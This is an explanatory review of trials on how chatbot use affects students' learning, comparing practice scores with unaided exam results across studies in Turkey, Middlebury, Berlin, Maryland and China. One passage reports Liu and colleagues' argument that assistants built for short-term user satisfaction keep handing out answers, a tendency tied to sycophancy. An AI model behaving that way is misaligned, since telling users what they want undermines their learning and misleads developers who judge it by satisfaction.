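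Students who were allowed to use AI thought it had raised others' scores by 11.2 points, nearly three times the actual effect. If the experiment had taught them how much AI helps, they should have given a lower figure for others too. They may instead have credited their own scores to their own ability. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of experienced software developers who expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. Afterwards the developers still believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower.

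Students in the experiment also rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10 right after studying. The average among students without AI had risen from about 1.6 to 4.8. The average among those allowed AI was almost the same, even though they scored 7.2 points higher on the test that followed.

In Turkey, students' self-ratings did not clearly reflect the loss, and at Middlebury they did not reflect the gain. This suggests that self-ratings are often too insensitive to detect gains or losses of this size, rather than always biased in favour of AI.

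Middlebury students were aware that AI can harm learning. When Contractor and Reyes asked how AI affects learning in college, 69% of those who described any effect named both a benefit and a harm. The most common harm was using AI as a shortcut, which 43% of all the answers mentioned. But students can know that shortcuts harm learning in general without knowing how much less they learned by taking one in a particular session.

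### User approval as a measure of learning

Companies and schools often judge a tool by whether people like it and want to keep using it. In the Turkish trial, that measure would have favoured both chatbots over books and notes, because students in both chatbot groups were willing to give up more exam time for AI help. Practice scores would also have favoured the chatbots. Only the exam showed that students who used GPT Base had learned less than students without AI.

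Students' approval would have given some indication of which chatbot was better for exam scores. Students would have given up more time for GPT Tutor than for GPT Base, and those with GPT Tutor also did better on the exam. The researchers do not report whether the difference in minutes was significant. Even if it was real, a school that had only GPT Base would have seen that students wanted it and would have had no reason to suspect harm.

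Rojas (2025) found that students in a course section with structured access to AI rated the course consistently higher than students in the section without it, but did not score higher on exams. At Middlebury, where test scores did rise, 88% of those who used AI said it was helpful. Students have given favourable opinions whether scores fell, stayed the same or rose, so these opinions are weak evidence of how AI affected scores. Deslauriers and colleagues similarly warn that student evaluations of teachers could reward an engaging lecturer over one whose students learn more.

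Students' evaluations can still be useful for measuring enjoyment. At Middlebury, students allowed to use AI rated the task about 11% more enjoyable, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Enjoyment could lead students to study more, but a single session of fixed length can't show whether it does.

Liu and colleagues argue that the problem starts before schools choose tools, because developers build AI assistants to satisfy users in the short term. They compare an assistant with a mentor whose student keeps asking for solutions to coding problems. A good mentor eventually notices that the student is coming to depend on her and stops giving the answers. An assistant designed to be as helpful as possible in the moment keeps answering, and because the user is satisfied, its developers see no sign that anything is wrong. The researchers see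 this as related to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear.

Liu and colleagues' experiments support part of this argument, since people who had used GPT-5 did worse when they had to work alone. But the researchers did not compare assistants trained for different goals or measure user satisfaction, so they did not test whether pursuing user satisfaction causes the worse performance.

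In the Turkish survey, GPT Tutor students were willing to give up at least as much exam time for AI help as GPT Base students were, even though GPT Tutor refused to give answers. Users therefore do not necessarily dislike a tutor that makes them work. However, the GPT Tutor students could not switch to GPT Base during the trial, and Liu and colleagues expect the temptation to get a quick answer to undermine tutoring modes that users have to select. They propose that developers also judge assistants by what people can do without them, which would require tests like the Turkish exam.

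## Have other trials of unrestricted chatbots found the same reversal?

Most other trials have not found this reversal. In short trials, students with an unrestricted chatbot have usually done better in practice than the control group, then scored about the same or higher on an exam without AI. Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which paid adults practised with GPT-5, came closest to the Turkish result. A few other trials found lower exam scores, but without a measured gain in practice.

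### A trial in which exam scores rose

The Middlebury trial is the most detailed example of a gain. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes report that the 211 students had up to 35 minutes to read about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in the AI group had ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, open on their computers and could use it however they liked. The control group could search the web but not use AI.

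Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, the students came back for a ten-question test and a second essay, again without help. The researchers had not told them to expect either, and no student reported studying the topic in between.

| | Control average | Effect of AI access | In SD | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight after studying | 56.3% | +7.2 points | +0.28 | 0.021 |
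| Test a week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points | +0.21 | 0.068 |
| Essay written while AI was available | 5.5 out of 10 | +0.45 | +0.34 | 0.024 |
| Unaided essay a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | +0.33 | +0.24 | 0.083 |

Both of the later gains narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the 95% interval for the later test runs from about −0.01 to +0.44 SD, so a loss as large as the 0.19 SD in the Turkish trial is unlikely. These estimates cover everyone in the AI group, including the roughly 30% who never used ChatGPT. Among students who did use it, the estimated gains were 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD on the second.

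Cheating inflated the AI group's gain on the first test. Proctors caught 2.9% of the control group breaking the rules, and the AI group's rate was 5.6 percentage points higher. When the researchers asked students a week later, 1% of the control group admitted using unauthorized help, and the AI group's rate was 9.6 points higher. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains 17% to 22% of the gain. Leaving out the students who admitted it cuts the gain by more, from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. On the second test, proctors saw no violations and no student admitted any, so the gain on that test is better evidence of learning, though the estimate is less precise.

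Both groups studied for about 33 minutes on average, but the AI group spent a smaller share of that time writing (by about 5 percentage points) and a larger share reading and searching (by 4 points). The tests covered facts and concepts, so swapping some writing for reading may have helped.

### Students who had ChatGPT explain and students who had it write

Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sort students by whether the chatbot had explained things to them, written for them, or both. The table compares each type of user with the whole control group, in standard deviations.

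| ChatGPT's role | Students | First test | Test a week later | Essay with AI | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Writing | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The bottom row looks like a reversal, but it includes only seven students. They had ChatGPT write for them and submitted by far the best essays, then did slightly worse than the control group on a test a week later. The 95% interval for that later test runs from about −1.0 to +0.5 SD. These students also chose to use ChatGPT this way and spent about 15% less time on the task than students who used it for explanations, so they may have been less interested.

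The 20 students in the middle row had ChatGPT write part of their essays, yet their estimated test scores were at least as high as those of students who asked only for explanations. Copying apparently did little harm to learning if students also used the chatbot to understand the topic.

The sorting changed between versions of the paper. In the July 2026 version, 49% of ChatGPT users were in the explaining group and 32% in the writing group. In the October version, the shares are 61% and 9%, with 27% in the mixed group. The estimated gain on the later test fell from 5.1 to 3.9 points, while the gain in the first essay, small and imprecise in July, became clearly significant. The overall benefit on tests appears in both versions, but the results by type of use depend heavily on how one classifies a few dozen conversations.

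### What the average of 14 trials includes

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other trials to see whether their result was unusual. Each trial had to randomly assign at least 50 participants, test them without AI, and include a control group with neither AI nor a special substitute such as a human tutor. The participants had to be students, not professionals or people recruited online. Each trial also needed an effect that could be expressed in standard deviations and a measure of that effect's precision.

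The average effect on unassisted tests was +0.19 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The researchers used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies between trials, so the interval describes only the average effect. AI could still lower scores in some classrooms.

This average does not isolate the effect of unrestricted chatbots, because it also includes tools with guardrails, such as GPT Tutor, Iris and Gemini's Guided Learning. When a trial had several results, the researchers first combined them into one, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. The best-known exam loss in this literature is GPT Base's −0.19 SD in the Turkish trial. GPT Tutor's result in the same trial, −0.01 SD, was more precise, so the two combine to about −0.06 SD before they enter the average.

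Some of the largest gains come from small trials with medical and dental students. With ordinary ChatGPT, Gan and colleagues found a gain of 0.40 SD among 110 students, Kavadella and colleagues 0.52 among 70, and Huang and colleagues 0.67 among 187. Ba and colleagues found a difference of −0.07 among 77 medical interns, but both groups scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a gain.

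Small trials are easier to publish when their results are striking, which would make the pooled average too high. Fan (2026) notes in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that a separate meta-analysis of AI in mathematics education found signs of substantial publication bias.

### Learning Python with an unrestricted tool

In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) found that novices with an AI code generator scored much higher in practice than the control group, but the same on the next test. The 69 participants, aged 10 to 17, spent seven sessions on 45 programming tasks. About half had Codex, an OpenAI model that turns plain English descriptions into code. The Codex group scored 80.1% on these tasks, compared with 44.4% for the control group.

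On a second test a week later, the AI group scored 59.1% on writing new code and the control group 49.8%. On modifying existing code, the scores were 47.5% and 34.8%. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither suggests that the AI group had forgotten more.

In about half of the tasks where they used Codex, the children submitted its code unchanged. But after each task, both groups received a correct solution and had to modify it without AI, so a child who had copied a loop without reading it then had to work out which line to change. This step may have prevented a loss, though the researchers did not test the training without it.

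Children who had done well on a pretest in Scratch, a simpler programming language, seemed to benefit most. A week after training, those who had used Codex scored 86% on writing code, while similar children without it scored 63%. Among children with low pretest scores, the figures were 34% and 36%.

In the first of the two Python experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, students with the chatbot solved 16.3 of the 24 exercises and the control group solved 15.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, those with the chatbot solved 18.0 and the control group solved 14.3.

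The practice gain was larger in the second experiment partly because the laboratory's computers had accidentally blocked copy and paste in the first. Once students could paste, they sent an average of 7.7 messages instead of 4.5, and the share asking for solutions rose from 42% to 64%. Students sent 42% of those requests for solutions before attempting the exercise.

Despite this, students with the chatbot got about one more question right out of 20 in the first experiment and two more in the second, but they had also done better on the test before the course. Adjusting for that and for students' backgrounds reduced the gains to 0.4 and 1.0 questions, and neither was statistically significant. Contractor and Reyes used the unadjusted differences of 0.25 and 0.42 SD in their average, while the adjusted differences are only about 0.09 and 0.20 SD.

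To see how copying affected learning, Lehmann and colleagues compared the chatbot users in the two experiments. Those who could paste solved 1.7 more exercises. But they scored 1.4 questions lower on the test than students without copy and paste who had solved the same number of exercises. In their regression, each exercise solved was associated with about 0.67 more correct test answers, which gives:

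effect on the test = 0.67 × 1.7 − 1.4 ≈ −0.25 questions

The researchers conclude that copying let students cover more topics but understand each one less, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. The evidence is indirect because the experiments took place three weeks apart with different students, and because the chatbot affected how many exercises students solved.

If this account is right, it could help explain the Turkish students' lower exam scores. The Python students who worked faster reached new topics that were on the test. The Turkish students had only four or five problems per session, so a student who copied all the answers in ten minutes lost understanding without covering more of the syllabus.

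### Reading a textbook with a chatbot

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 university students in Berlin had 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook. One group had only the text. A second also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that looked up relevant passages in the text before replying, and a third got the same chatbot after reading for ten minutes without it. Everyone then took a 25-question test and earned money for correct answers.

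The researchers had predicted that delaying access to the chatbot would help by making students read first. Instead, students who had the chatbot from the start scored 0.34 SD above the control group, while those who had to wait scored 0.13 SD above it, a difference that was not significant. The difference between the two chatbot groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), but there was no sign that early access did harm.

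Students with immediate access still did the reading themselves. On average they read for nearly six minutes before asking anything, and they sent about six messages in total. Fischer and colleagues suggest that immediate access let them clear up confusion as it arose, while students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the chatbot appeared.

The result calls for caution, partly because nobody in the experiment could take notes or highlight the text. The control group could therefore only read a PDF for 25 minutes, which is worse than how most students revise. The researchers also worked with a co-founder of the company that makes the chatbot. The trial had no practice score, so it can show whether exam scores fell but not how students performed with the AI.

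### Trials with an exam loss

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports an exam loss after a much longer delay. Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. He randomly assigned half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to use any AI. About 45 days later, 85 of the students took a surprise test. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5% and the others 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD (95% interval 0.24 to 1.12).

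The ChatGPT group also studied much less, for 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap from 1.1 to 0.65 points out of 10, so shorter study may explain about 40% of it. Barcaui gives an interval of 0.19 to 1.11 for the adjusted gap and concludes that ChatGPT also did harm in other ways. But the standard errors he reports for the two adjusted averages, 0.24 and 0.23, imply a wider interval that starts at about zero, so study time could explain most of the loss.

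Some features of the study make the result harder to interpret. Each student prepared a single topic, but the test covered all the topics, so much of it may have measured what students picked up elsewhere. Barcaui did not check whether the control group had avoided AI, though secret use would probably have narrowed the gap. He also did not test anyone right after the talks. He assumed that both groups' forgetting curves started at 100%, so the curves can't show whether the ChatGPT group learned less or forgot faster.

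Shen and Tamkin studied professional software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to Fan, those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower (0.74 SD) on a later quiz and did not finish their tasks significantly faster. This is not a full reversal either, because the engineers gained little while they had the AI. Those who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who delegated the work, but they chose how to use it, so the difference may not be due to their approach.

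The average by Contractor and Reyes includes none of these losses. Their rule about students excludes both the software engineers and the paid adults studied by Liu and colleagues. Barcaui's trial appears to meet all their requirements but is not among the 14. Including these trials would lower the average, though by how much depends on how comparable one thinks they are.

### Results for unrestricted tools alone

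The table leaves out every tool with guardrails and every group that received instructions on how to use AI. Effects are in standard deviations, relative to people who had no AI. A dash means there was no practice score.

| Trial and subject | People | Practice | Unassisted exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish trial, mathematics | 562 | +0.48 | −0.19 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions with pretest | 585 | Higher | −0.20 |
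| Kazemitabaar and colleagues, Python | 69 | +1.67 | −0.05 next day, +0.28 after a week |
| Lehmann and colleagues, Python without pasting | 107 | +0.19 | +0.09 |
| Lehmann and colleagues, Python with pasting | 69 | +0.53 | +0.20 |
| Bassner and colleagues, Java | 275 in three groups | Higher | −0.01 |
| Franco and colleagues, Esperanto | 572 in three groups | Fewer questions attempted | +0.04 |
| Hou and colleagues, construction engineering | 95 in three groups | – | +0.09 |
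| Fischer and colleagues, economics | 214 | – | +0.34 |
| Contractor and Reyes, technical topics | 211 | +0.34 (essay) | +0.28 at once, +0.21 after a week |
| Barcaui, artificial intelligence | 85 | – | −0.68 after 45 days |

The figures for Lehmann and colleagues are the adjusted ones, and the week-later figure for Kazemitabaar and colleagues is for writing new code.

The typical effect on exams is still positive when tools with guardrails are excluded. Among the unrestricted tools in the pool of 14 trials, including the medical ones, the median effect is about +0.09 SD. This is lower than the pooled average of 0.19 SD, partly because of the adjustment to the Python results.

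Several of the small differences are too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the Turkish one. For example, the next-day Python test, with 69 children, found a difference of −0.05 SD, with an interval from about −0.5 to +0.4 SD. The best evidence against a general reversal comes from the Middlebury and Berlin trials, where students with the chatbot scored significantly higher than the control group.

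### Why the results might differ

These trials differ in many ways, so comparing them can suggest causes but can't establish them. The table shows some of the conditions that varied.

| Trial | Main task | Study time | Exam | What the control group had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish trial | Solving problems | Fixed | Same session | Textbook and notes, no laptop |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Writing code | Own pace over seven sessions | Next day and a week later | Documentation, instructors' feedback, correct solutions |
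| Lehmann and colleagues | Writing code | Fixed | Straight after | Explanations, examples, instant marking |
| Fischer and colleagues | Reading | Fixed | Straight after | Textbook excerpt, no note-taking |
| Contractor and Reyes | Reading and essay writing | Up to 35 minutes | Straight after and a week later | The web |
| Barcaui | Preparing a talk | Free over two weeks | 45 days later | Course notes, library, the web |

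One obvious possible explanation for the disagreement between trials is GPT Base's error rate of about half, which researchers have tested more directly than any other explanation. Liu and colleagues still found a loss when GPT-5 had the correct solutions. But the chatbot in the experiments by Lehmann and colleagues could solve every exercise, and its users did no worse than the control group. Trials of accurate chatbots have therefore had both outcomes, so errors alone can't explain the disagreement.

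The timing of the exam does not explain the disagreement either, at least for delays of up to a week. If students who used chatbots forgot the material faster, their scores should keep up at first and then fall behind. Contractor and Reyes tested the same students twice, as did Kazemitabaar and colleagues, and neither study found a loss a week later. However, taking a first test helps people remember the material, so both the control and AI groups may have forgotten less than they otherwise would have. These trials don't show whether a delay as long as the 45 days in Barcaui's trial matters, because none of them tested the same students both soon after studying and that much later.

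A difference in study time can't explain the Turkish loss, because both groups had the same time to practise. But study time probably matters when students can stop whenever they like, as in Barcaui's trial. Contractor and Reyes report that Strömberg and colleagues found AI lowered exam scores among Chinese secondary students, mainly for those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as those without it scored the same. But students who rush may differ in other ways, and none of these researchers assigned study time at random.

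Exam results are also harder to interpret when students control their own study time. *The GPT Surprise* (2024) describes an experiment in a free online programming class that offered 3,581 of 5,831 learners access to GPT-4. The offer reduced their engagement with the course. Only 14% of those offered GPT-4 used it before an optional exam, and fewer than half of all learners took that exam. Differences in who took the exam could therefore hide an effect on learning or look like one.

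The Turkish students earned marks for practice, which gave them a reason to copy. But researchers also rewarded the Middlebury students for good essays, giving them lottery tickets for essay quality as well as for correct test answers, and their test scores rose. Liu and colleagues' participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and their scores fell. So scores can fall without rewards for practice, and such rewards don't always lower them. In the closest thing to an experiment on this, Maier and colleagues deducted points for relying on the assistant, which reduced its use but did not measurably improve learning.

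The type of task is a more promising explanation, though still a conjecture. The two clearest gains in short trials came when students read about something new, and the Turkish loss came when they solved problems. A student who copies the answer to a problem skips the work she will have to do in the exam. A student reading about economics has no final answer to copy, and if she asks for an explanation, she still has something to read and understand. In an essay-writing experiment with 117 people, which Fan summarizes, ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned, a result between the reading gains and the problem-solving loss.

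This pattern has exceptions. Hou and colleagues' students were also reviewing ideas when they used a chatbot freely, but they gained almost nothing. Barcaui's students mostly read and summarized, and did worse. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to teach the same topic with the same chatbot and randomly assign students to either read or solve problems.

The effect of what the control group had to work with is also untested. The Turkish control students' textbooks, notes and teacher's review may have been about as useful as a chatbot that was often wrong. Their lack of laptops probably mattered little, since GPT Tutor's users had laptops too. The Berlin control group had much less to work with, and the chatbot there produced the largest gain of the short trials in the table. That would make sense if a chatbot helps most when the alternative is poor. But the children in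 the Python trial had human feedback and correct solutions whether or not they used Codex, and those with Codex still did no worse. An experiment could settle this by comparing the same chatbot with two control groups given different amounts of help.

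## What happens over a term or longer?

In the short trials, researchers decided when students could use a chatbot and on which problems, but over a whole term students make those choices themselves. They can ask for help before or after trying a problem, switch to a different chatbot or ignore AI. They can spend any time they save on more study or on something else. Contractor and Reyes found that students still did somewhat better a week after one session with ChatGPT, but a single session can't show what happens when students make these choices every day.

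Longer studies are more realistic but harder to interpret. Researchers can't keep a control group away from ChatGPT for a semester, so a trial of a particular tool compares students who have it with students who may be using something similar. The largest studies were not randomized, so their conclusions depend on how well the researchers ruled out other explanations.

### A tutor that few students opened

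The University of Maryland built a chatbot called the Virtual Study Assistant, which runs on GPT-4o and looks up passages in an instructor's course materials before it replies. According to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study it before the university offered it to all 40,000 students. The trial ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The results are in a working paper by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. (This is a different team from the one that ran the GPT-5 experiments.)

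The researchers assigned the assistant to instructors rather than to individual students. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and chose at random which members of each group would add the assistant to their course site. Fifteen added it and 15 taught without it. Comparing instructors only within these groups avoids comparing a hard chemistry course with an easy course in another subject. The researchers analysed all the courses together, and then only the groups in which every instructor taught the same course, where the comparison is closest.

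| Outcome | Effect of access, sections of the same course |
|---|---|
| Final course grade | −0.37 SD |
| Pages viewed on the course site | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 SD |
| Participation in online course activities | −0.90 SD |

Across all courses, the declines in activity were similar, but the estimated effect on grades was smaller (−0.29 SD) and not statistically significant at the 5% level. The abstract of another version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (October 2026), gives only the larger figure. *AI la facultate*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech.ro, reports grade losses of 4.1 points out of 100 in sections of the same course, which had 1,353 students, and 2.9 points overall.

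The estimated loss was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, as for other students. The researchers found little other evidence that the effects varied between groups.

Access to the assistant did not raise homework scores in this trial. The estimated effects were close to zero or negative. At most, the trial supports only the second half of the pattern, lower exam scores, and that evidence is indirect. A final grade usually combines exams with coursework that students do at home, where they can use AI, so it doesn't cleanly measure what they can do alone.

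### Can a chatbot harm students who never use it?

Only about 15% of the students who had access to the assistant ever used it, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that such large effects are not believable when so few students used the assistant. Bartanen praises the trial's ambition but thinks many of the main claims in the trial's paper are unsupported or wrong.

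Some arithmetic supports his doubts. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, their losses would have to account for the whole average. With 14.63% of students using it and an average loss of 2.88 points, each user would have lost

2.88 ÷ 0.1463 ≈ 20 points out of 100.

Participation among users would have had to fall by around six standard deviations. A few questions to a chatbot can't plausibly cause changes that large. The effects must therefore have reached students who never opened the assistant, or something other than the assistant caused them.

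The University of Maryland's own summary, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, acknowledges that the findings held even for students who had access but did not use the tool. The day after Bartanen's post, the university published an interview with Rice, who is also the paper's senior author. In Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), she suggests that offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable and so led students to use other chatbots. She does not mention Bartanen's criticism, but her explanation is the obvious answer to it.

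Her explanation is possible, but it would mean that the trial tested the effect of a signal more than the effect of a tutor. The signal would also have to have been strong. College students already use AI widely, as nearly all of the control group did in the econometrics course that Gallegos studied. A link on a course site would have had to change the habits of students who ignored it, enough to lower the average grade by 3 or 4 points.

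The other possibility is that the two sets of instructors differed. Course grades usually come from the instructor, not from blind graders as in the Turkish trial, and some instructors mark more generously than others. Suppose instructors' average grades vary with a standard deviation of 5 points for reasons unrelated to AI. The gap between two random groups of 15 instructors would then have a standard error of 5 × √(2/15), or about 1.8 points, so a gap of 2.9 points would not be very unusual.

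Participation depends even more on the instructor. The measure counts discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, so an instructor who sets a weekly online quiz will record much more participation than one who gives quizzes on paper. Playtech.ro reports that the groups did not differ significantly in the share of assignments students handed in or in whether they met deadlines. This is easier to explain if the instructors with the assistant set fewer online activities than if students' effort collapsed generally.

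The paper reports 30 instructors and 2,379 students, while a conference listing, EDUCAUSE's *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, describes a study of over 40 instructors and 3,000 students. The larger figures may describe an earlier plan. But if a quarter of the instructors left after random assignment, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

The trial gives good evidence that adding this chatbot to a course, with little guidance, did not raise grades, but much weaker evidence that it lowered them. It provides almost no evidence about guardrails, because the assistant answered directly by default and only two instructors had the mode that guided students towards an answer turned on at the end of term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own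 work.

### Tutors that wait to be asked

Students often make little use of a tutor when it is optional. Chalkbeat's *AI can help students learn new material* describes a two-year experiment in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Researchers randomly assigned low-performing students either to Khan Academy, a website with mathematics lessons and exercises, or to a mixture of other programs and small-group teaching. The Khan Academy students also had Khanmigo, an AI tutor with guardrails, but used it on only about a third of the days they worked on the site. Many of their messages to it were off topic or attempts to get the answer.

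By the second year, the Khan Academy students were improving faster than the comparison group, but the researchers did not think the AI was responsible. The experiment could not isolate Khanmigo's effect, because every student who had it also had the lessons and exercises. The experiment shows why a tutor that works in a laboratory might do little in a school. In the Sierra Leone trial, where test scores rose, the chatbot was part of scheduled lessons, so students did not have to seek it out.

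Jing Liu's other recent study, which Barshay describes, also suggests that teachers can increase use. About 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to Goblins, a mathematics site with an AI tutor, and their teachers chose which problems to assign. Half the students solved at least two problems a week. They scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used the site less or not at all. However, the amount of practice was not randomly assigned, and keener students may have practised more and learned more anyway.

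### Better homework and unchanged exams

*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that comes closer to the practise-then-test design. The trial tested GPTutor, a system unrelated to the Turkish trial's GPT Tutor, in a university discrete mathematics course. Students in the course learn to write proofs, which are step-by-step arguments that a statement must be true.

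GPTutor had two parts, a proof reviewer and a chatbot. Students had to paste their own attempt into the reviewer, which highlighted and commented on passages with problems, using the instructor's solution as a reference. They could not reply to it. The chatbot, based on GPT-4o, was instructed to ask questions and give partial hints, and not to give answers. Some students pressed it for solutions, but two researchers who checked 80 conversations found none in which it gave an answer.

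Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 155 volunteers to get GPTutor after either the first or the second midterm exam. This design makes it easier to recruit students because everyone eventually gets the tool, but it leaves only a short period when one group has it and the other doesn't. The table shows how much higher or lower the early group scored, after adjusting for earlier homework or the first midterm.

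| Assessment | Who had GPTutor | Early group's difference, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework 5 and 6 | Early group only | +2.7 | 0.026 |
| Midterm 2 | Early group only | −2.3 | 0.134 |
| Homework 7 and 8 | Both groups | +1.1 | 0.432 |
| Midterm 3 | Both groups | +2.5 | 0.283 |

The first two rows matter most because access differed only in the period they cover. Students with GPTutor did about 0.23 SD better on homework but no better on the exam. The trial therefore shows a gain in practice scores but does not establish a drop in exam scores. The estimate for Midterm 2 is negative but not significant, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 5.4 points to a gain of 0.7. A reversal may have occurred that the trial was too small to confirm.

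Better homework scores and unchanged exam scores match GPT Tutor's result in Turkey, probably for a similar reason. A student can revise a homework proof until the comments stop, but on an exam she gets one attempt and no comments. The early group had also used GPTutor for only two assignments before Midterm 2, which is little time to get better at proofs.

Students could use any other resource for homework, including other chatbots, so the trial measured what GPTutor added to the help they already had. For that reason, Chen and colleagues describe their comparisons as associations, not as the isolated effect of GPTutor. This is perhaps too cautious for the first two rows of the table, since random assignment does identify the effect of being offered GPTutor when other help is available.

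Their caution applies more strongly to a second analysis, of how much each student used the chatbot and the proof reviewer. Between the second and third midterms, when everyone had access, students who sent the chatbot more messages later scored lower on Midterm 3, by about 3 points for every extra 100 messages. Use of the proof reviewer had no detectable association with scores.

Students who used the chatbot more may have scored lower because struggling students ask for more help. Those with lower Midterm 2 scores did use it more, as did those with less confidence in their mathematical ability. Chen and colleagues adjusted for both, and heavier use was still associated with lower Midterm 3 scores. But one exam is an imperfect measure of how well a student is coping. A student who fell behind after Midterm 2 would probably have sent more messages and done worse on Midterm 3, even if the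 chatbot had helped her. The researchers accept that the chatbot may not have caused the lower scores, and suggest treating heavy use as a warning that a student needs support.

Rojas found a similar gap between classwork and exams in his own course. For a semester, one section had AI, while the morning section got advice on studying without it. The AI section did better on in-class activities but scored no higher on exams. Engagement rose with AI in this course but fell at Maryland. With only two sections, however, the difference in classwork could have come from the hour of the class or the mix of students. The Maryland trial is larger but has the same problem, since its result depends on 30 instructors.

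### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

The largest apparent reversal comes from a study without random assignment. David Strömberg of Stockholm University and Victor Lei and Wu Yanhui of the University of Hong Kong followed nearly 27,000 secondary-school pupils in a county in central China from September 2022 to June 2025. About 80% of the pupils reported using AI models such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and the researchers compared them with the rest.

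| Outcome | Difference associated with AI use |
|---|---|
| Homework scores | 18% higher |
| Time per homework assignment | 45 minutes instead of 64 |
| Monthly exams, within six months | 20% lower |
| High-school entrance exam (*zhongkao*), after two years | 24% lower |
| University entrance exam (*gaokao*), after two years | 18% lower |

The figures come from Zhang (2026), in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*. They show higher practice scores and lower exam scores in ordinary schoolwork, across all subjects and over a much longer period than the four sessions in Turkey. Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* reports that homework scores used to predict exam results, but now the pupils with the highest homework scores are more likely to do badly in exams. If so, teachers have lost one of their main ways of spotting who needs help.

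The estimate comes from comparing users with non-users, who may also have differed in other ways. This problem is smaller because the records begin two months before the release of ChatGPT, so researchers can compare how much each group's scores changed after AI arrived. A pupil who was always weak at mathematics would have had low scores before AI too, so those scores would not be mistaken for an effect of AI.

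Comparing changes in scores doesn't help if something else changed at the same time. A 15-year-old who loses interest in school may start using a chatbot to get homework out of the way, but her exam scores would have dropped anyway. The non-users may also be an unusual group. When four in five pupils use AI, those who don't may have strict parents, who might also arrange more tutoring as an entrance exam approaches. Both problems would make AI look more harmful than it is. Dishonest answers would probably make it look less harmful, since pupils who hid their AI use would have lowered the average of the reported non-users.

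Homework scores rose while exam scores fell, which makes some explanations less likely. If chatbot users had simply become less able or less diligent, their homework should have got worse too. But the two changes could have different causes. A pupil who has lost interest might get higher homework marks because the chatbot does her homework, and lower exam marks because she has stopped studying. The chatbot would then have caused the first change but not necessarily the second.

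The loss was concentrated among pupils who rushed their homework, as one would expect if copying caused it. But this isn't a fair test, because pupils chose how long to spend. A pupil who spends an hour on an assignment with a chatbot that could finish it in minutes is probably more conscientious than the average non-user. Her conscientiousness might explain her good exam result as much as the way she used AI does.

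The size of the loss also calls for some caution. A 20% loss on an exam with an average of 70 would be 14 points, which is a lot to lose in six months. The Turkish trial's 17% loss was only 5.4 points, on a hard exam. Zhang describes an effect that takes two years to emerge fully, but the loss on monthly exams had already reached 20% within six months, and the loss on the *gaokao* was slightly smaller. These are different exams taken by pupils of different ages, so the percentages don't show whether the loss grows over time.

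### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian and colleagues avoided several of these difficulties by not asking students whether they used AI. Instead, they compared two kinds of mathematics problem on ALEKS, an online platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems require them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which was much harder to hand over to a chatbot.

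If students had become generally faster or lazier, the time they spent on both kinds of problem should have fallen. If chatbots were responsible, the time should have fallen mainly on word problems, and only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The researchers fitted this equation to 3.2 million records of students working on problems between 2015 and 2025:

log(time) = topic + quarter + β × (word problem × quarters since ChatGPT)

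The topic term accounts for some topics taking longer than others, and the quarter term accounts for anything that affected the whole platform at once. β is the extra change in time spent on word problems in each quarter after ChatGPT's release. This is a difference-in-differences design, which uses the change in one group to estimate how another would have changed without the intervention.

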